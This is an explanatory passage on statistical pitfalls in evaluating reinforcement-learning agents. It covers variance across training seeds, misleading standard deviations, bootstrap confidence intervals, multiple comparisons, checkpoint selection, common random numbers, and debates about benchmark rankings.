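Two runs of the same algorithm can produce very different policies, because the initial network and the random experiences differ. One policy's return also varies from episode to episode. If R is the number of training runs and E the number of test episodes for each, the variance of the overall average is

(variance between runs) / R + (variance between episodes) / (R × E)

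Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 100 between training runs and 200 between episodes of the same policy. Testing one policy for 1,000 episodes estimates that policy's mean score with a standard error of only 6. As an estimate of the algorithm's average score, the same result has an error of about 100, because more episodes don't reduce the variation between training runs. Training ten policies and testing each for ten episodes reduces that error to 37, with a tenth as many test episodes.

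The standard deviations that Wikman and colleagues report describe ten test episodes of one policy. Because VDPO's reset seed is fixed, its standard deviation is 0.00 in 14 of the 15 noise-free combinations of robot and simulated delay. On Walker2d with queueing delays, VDPO scored 5,203 with a standard deviation of 0, while ACDA scored 4,486 with a standard deviation of 56. The zero is not evidence that VDPO's lead would hold from other starting positions or in other training runs. With 5% action noise, the episodes did differ, and VDPO scored 2,144 with a standard deviation of 1,651.

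The standard deviation can be misleading even when it is calculated from many training runs. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained PPO and SAC 100 times on each of 59 robot-control tasks. For about two thirds of the results, a statistical test rejected a normal distribution. On a pendulum swing-up task, about 30% of PPO's runs failed, and those runs fell more than one standard deviation from the mean.

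For example, if 70% of runs score 800 and 30% score 0, the mean is 560 and the standard deviation is about 367. The usual shaded band would run from 193 to 927, which leaves out every failed run and includes scores that no run achieved. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which here is 0 to 800. Five runs are too few to estimate those percentiles well. Patterson and colleagues (2024) proposed tolerance intervals, which widen the range when there are few runs, though Tanaka and Mahmood find them harder to interpret.

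A narrow range of scores isn't always a good sign, because agents that always fail vary very little. For this reason, Tanaka and Mahmood left out tasks on which even an algorithm's good runs scored below 200 out of 1,000. A strong disturbance can also narrow the range by making every run equally bad.

### Intervals and many comparisons

Unlike a percentile range, a confidence interval shows how precisely the experiment has estimated an average, so it shrinks as the number of runs grows, even if a third of the runs still fail.

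Agarwal and colleagues tested how much such averages depend on luck. They trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew smaller sets of those runs. Most published comparisons on this benchmark had used three or five runs. Comparing algorithms reliably by the usual summary, the median score across games, took about 50 to 100 runs.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends the interquartile mean and the stratified bootstrap for smaller experiments. The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of all scores and averages the rest, which makes it less variable than the median. The stratified bootstrap estimates the uncertainty in that mean. It draws runs at random within each task, with repeats allowed, recalculates the mean, and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of the recalculated means form the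 confidence interval. With only three runs, the intervals were too narrow.

In robustness tests, the interquartile mean can hide failures. If noise makes 20% of runs fail completely, all of them can fall in the lowest-scoring quarter, which the interquartile mean drops, so the score may hardly change. Agarwal and colleagues also suggest performance profiles, which plot the share of runs above each score and would show these failures.

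A benchmark with six tasks, four kinds of disturbance and three levels of each also produces 72 comparisons between two agents. If the agents were equally good everywhere, testing each comparison at the 5% level would still produce three or four "significant" differences on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one such difference would be about 97%. To reduce this risk, a team can choose its main comparison in advance or require stronger evidence from each test. Agarwal and colleagues prefer reporting intervals for the size of a difference to declaring it significant or not, but a reader who picks the most striking of 72 intervals can still mistake chance for a real difference.

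### The best checkpoint or the last

An agent's performance often rises and falls during training, so a team has to decide which saved policy, or checkpoint, to report. Wikman and colleagues reported the best result from 100 checks of ten episodes each. Luck inflates a maximum like this more when the task is noisier.

An agent that has stopped improving might have a true return of 800 on the clean task and 600 with noise, with standard deviations between episodes of 50 and 200. The best of 100 independent checks would be about 840 on the clean task and 759 with noise. If those best scores were published, they would show a loss of 81 points, although noise lowers the true return by 200.

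The choice of evaluation procedure can also reverse a ranking. Among the Atari algorithms that Agarwal and colleagues studied, CURL had appeared to be better than DER, but CURL's published scores came from a procedure that involved taking a maximum. Under the same procedure, DER scored far above those published results.

Reporting the last checkpoint avoids this bias, though it may miss a better policy from earlier in training. In *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) compared ways to choose the policy for PPO on seven control tasks, with 30 seeds each. One option was to test checkpoints during training on five separate episodes and keep the best, which required about 20% more interaction with the simulator. The team then measured the quality of all policies on 500 other starting states, so that luck during selection would not inflate the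 final scores.

The policy chosen this way beat the last one in about 66% of comparisons. Still, in 20 of 21 combinations of task and training phase, the last policy typically achieved at least three quarters of the improvement from the worst policy so far to the best. Echevarrieta and colleagues chose the number of test episodes and the 20% budget because these settings worked best on the same training runs, so the advantage may be somewhat smaller elsewhere.

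Choosing a checkpoint is a form of tuning, so a team testing how an agent copes with an unexpected sensor fault should choose the checkpoint on clean episodes.

### The same bad luck for every agent

One agent may score higher only because it drew easier starting positions or smaller errors. A tester can prevent this by giving both agents the same starting positions and random disturbances, a method called common random numbers, and then comparing their scores episode by episode.

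When a tester compares the boat policy that trusts each noisy reading with the one that corrects half of it, the difference between their costs at a given step has a variance of 26 if the runs use separate random numbers. The variance falls to 10 if both boats meet the same waves and the same sensor errors, so the tester needs only about 40% as many episodes for the same precision.

If the agent and the noise wrapper share one random-number generator, an agent that draws an extra number to choose its action changes all the noise that follows. Each source of randomness should therefore have its own generator, restarted with a known seed for every episode. VDPO's fixed seed would have been harmless if it had been one of a long list of seeds that every agent used in turn.

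Ouerdane and colleagues use common random numbers for their paired intervals, and Echevarrieta and colleagues start all policies from the same 500 states. Pairing test episodes reduces the testing needed, but it doesn't remove the variation between training runs, so a team still has to train as many policies.

### Do rankings carry over to other problems?

Better statistics can establish that one agent beats another on a benchmark, but not that the result matters for other problems. Vinitsky (2026), in *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms*, argues that every paper on a new algorithm is implicitly a claim about some other, unnamed problem. Vinitsky's theory, offered without data, is that readers can't check this claim from scores on standard tasks, so they keep using PPO, which has already worked in games, robotics and language models. PPO's simplicity might explain its continued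 use equally well.

Other critics object to the emphasis on scores. Echevarrieta and colleagues cite Jordan and colleagues (2024) on the field's focus on final performance. Ouerdane and colleagues describe a growing demand for controlled tests that show how and when an algorithm works. Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026) write in *From Pixels to Digital Agents* that researchers often choose environments for their popularity, even when a popular environment doesn't suit the question.

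Vinitsky proposes testing each change on a very large number of tasks and applying an agreed rule for ranking. The rule would still have to weight the tasks, and the example with maxima of 1,000 and 50 shows how much can depend on the weights. Computing time is another obstacle. Vinitsky cites Patterson and colleagues' finding that even 50 seeds can be too few. Each ACDA training run took 18 to 24 hours, so ten runs for each of Wikman and colleagues' 25 combinations of robot and delay would occupy one graphics processor for about 190 to 250 days. Faster simulators help, but Vinitsky concedes that they favour algorithms that spend most of their time collecting experience over those that spend most of it updating their networks.

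There is a good case for shared benchmarks despite these objections. When each team picks its own noise level, it can pick one at which its agent leads. Eimer's *Is My RL Algorithm a Good Tool?* recommends a common benchmark with fixed evaluation settings. Such a benchmark makes that harder and lets later teams reuse earlier results instead of retraining every rival agent. Shared criticism also seems to have improved practice. On the podcast TalkRL, a co-author of Agarwal and colleagues' paper said that experiments with very few seeds and undisclosed use of maximum scores had become less common.

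Tests of noise and delay can also narrow the gap that worries Vinitsky, because a developer who is targeting a particular machine can record its errors and replay them in the simulator, as Wikman and colleagues did with WiFi delays. If teams publish the score of every run at every disturbance level, readers who care about the worst runs, or about one noise level, can rank the agents accordingly without retraining them.
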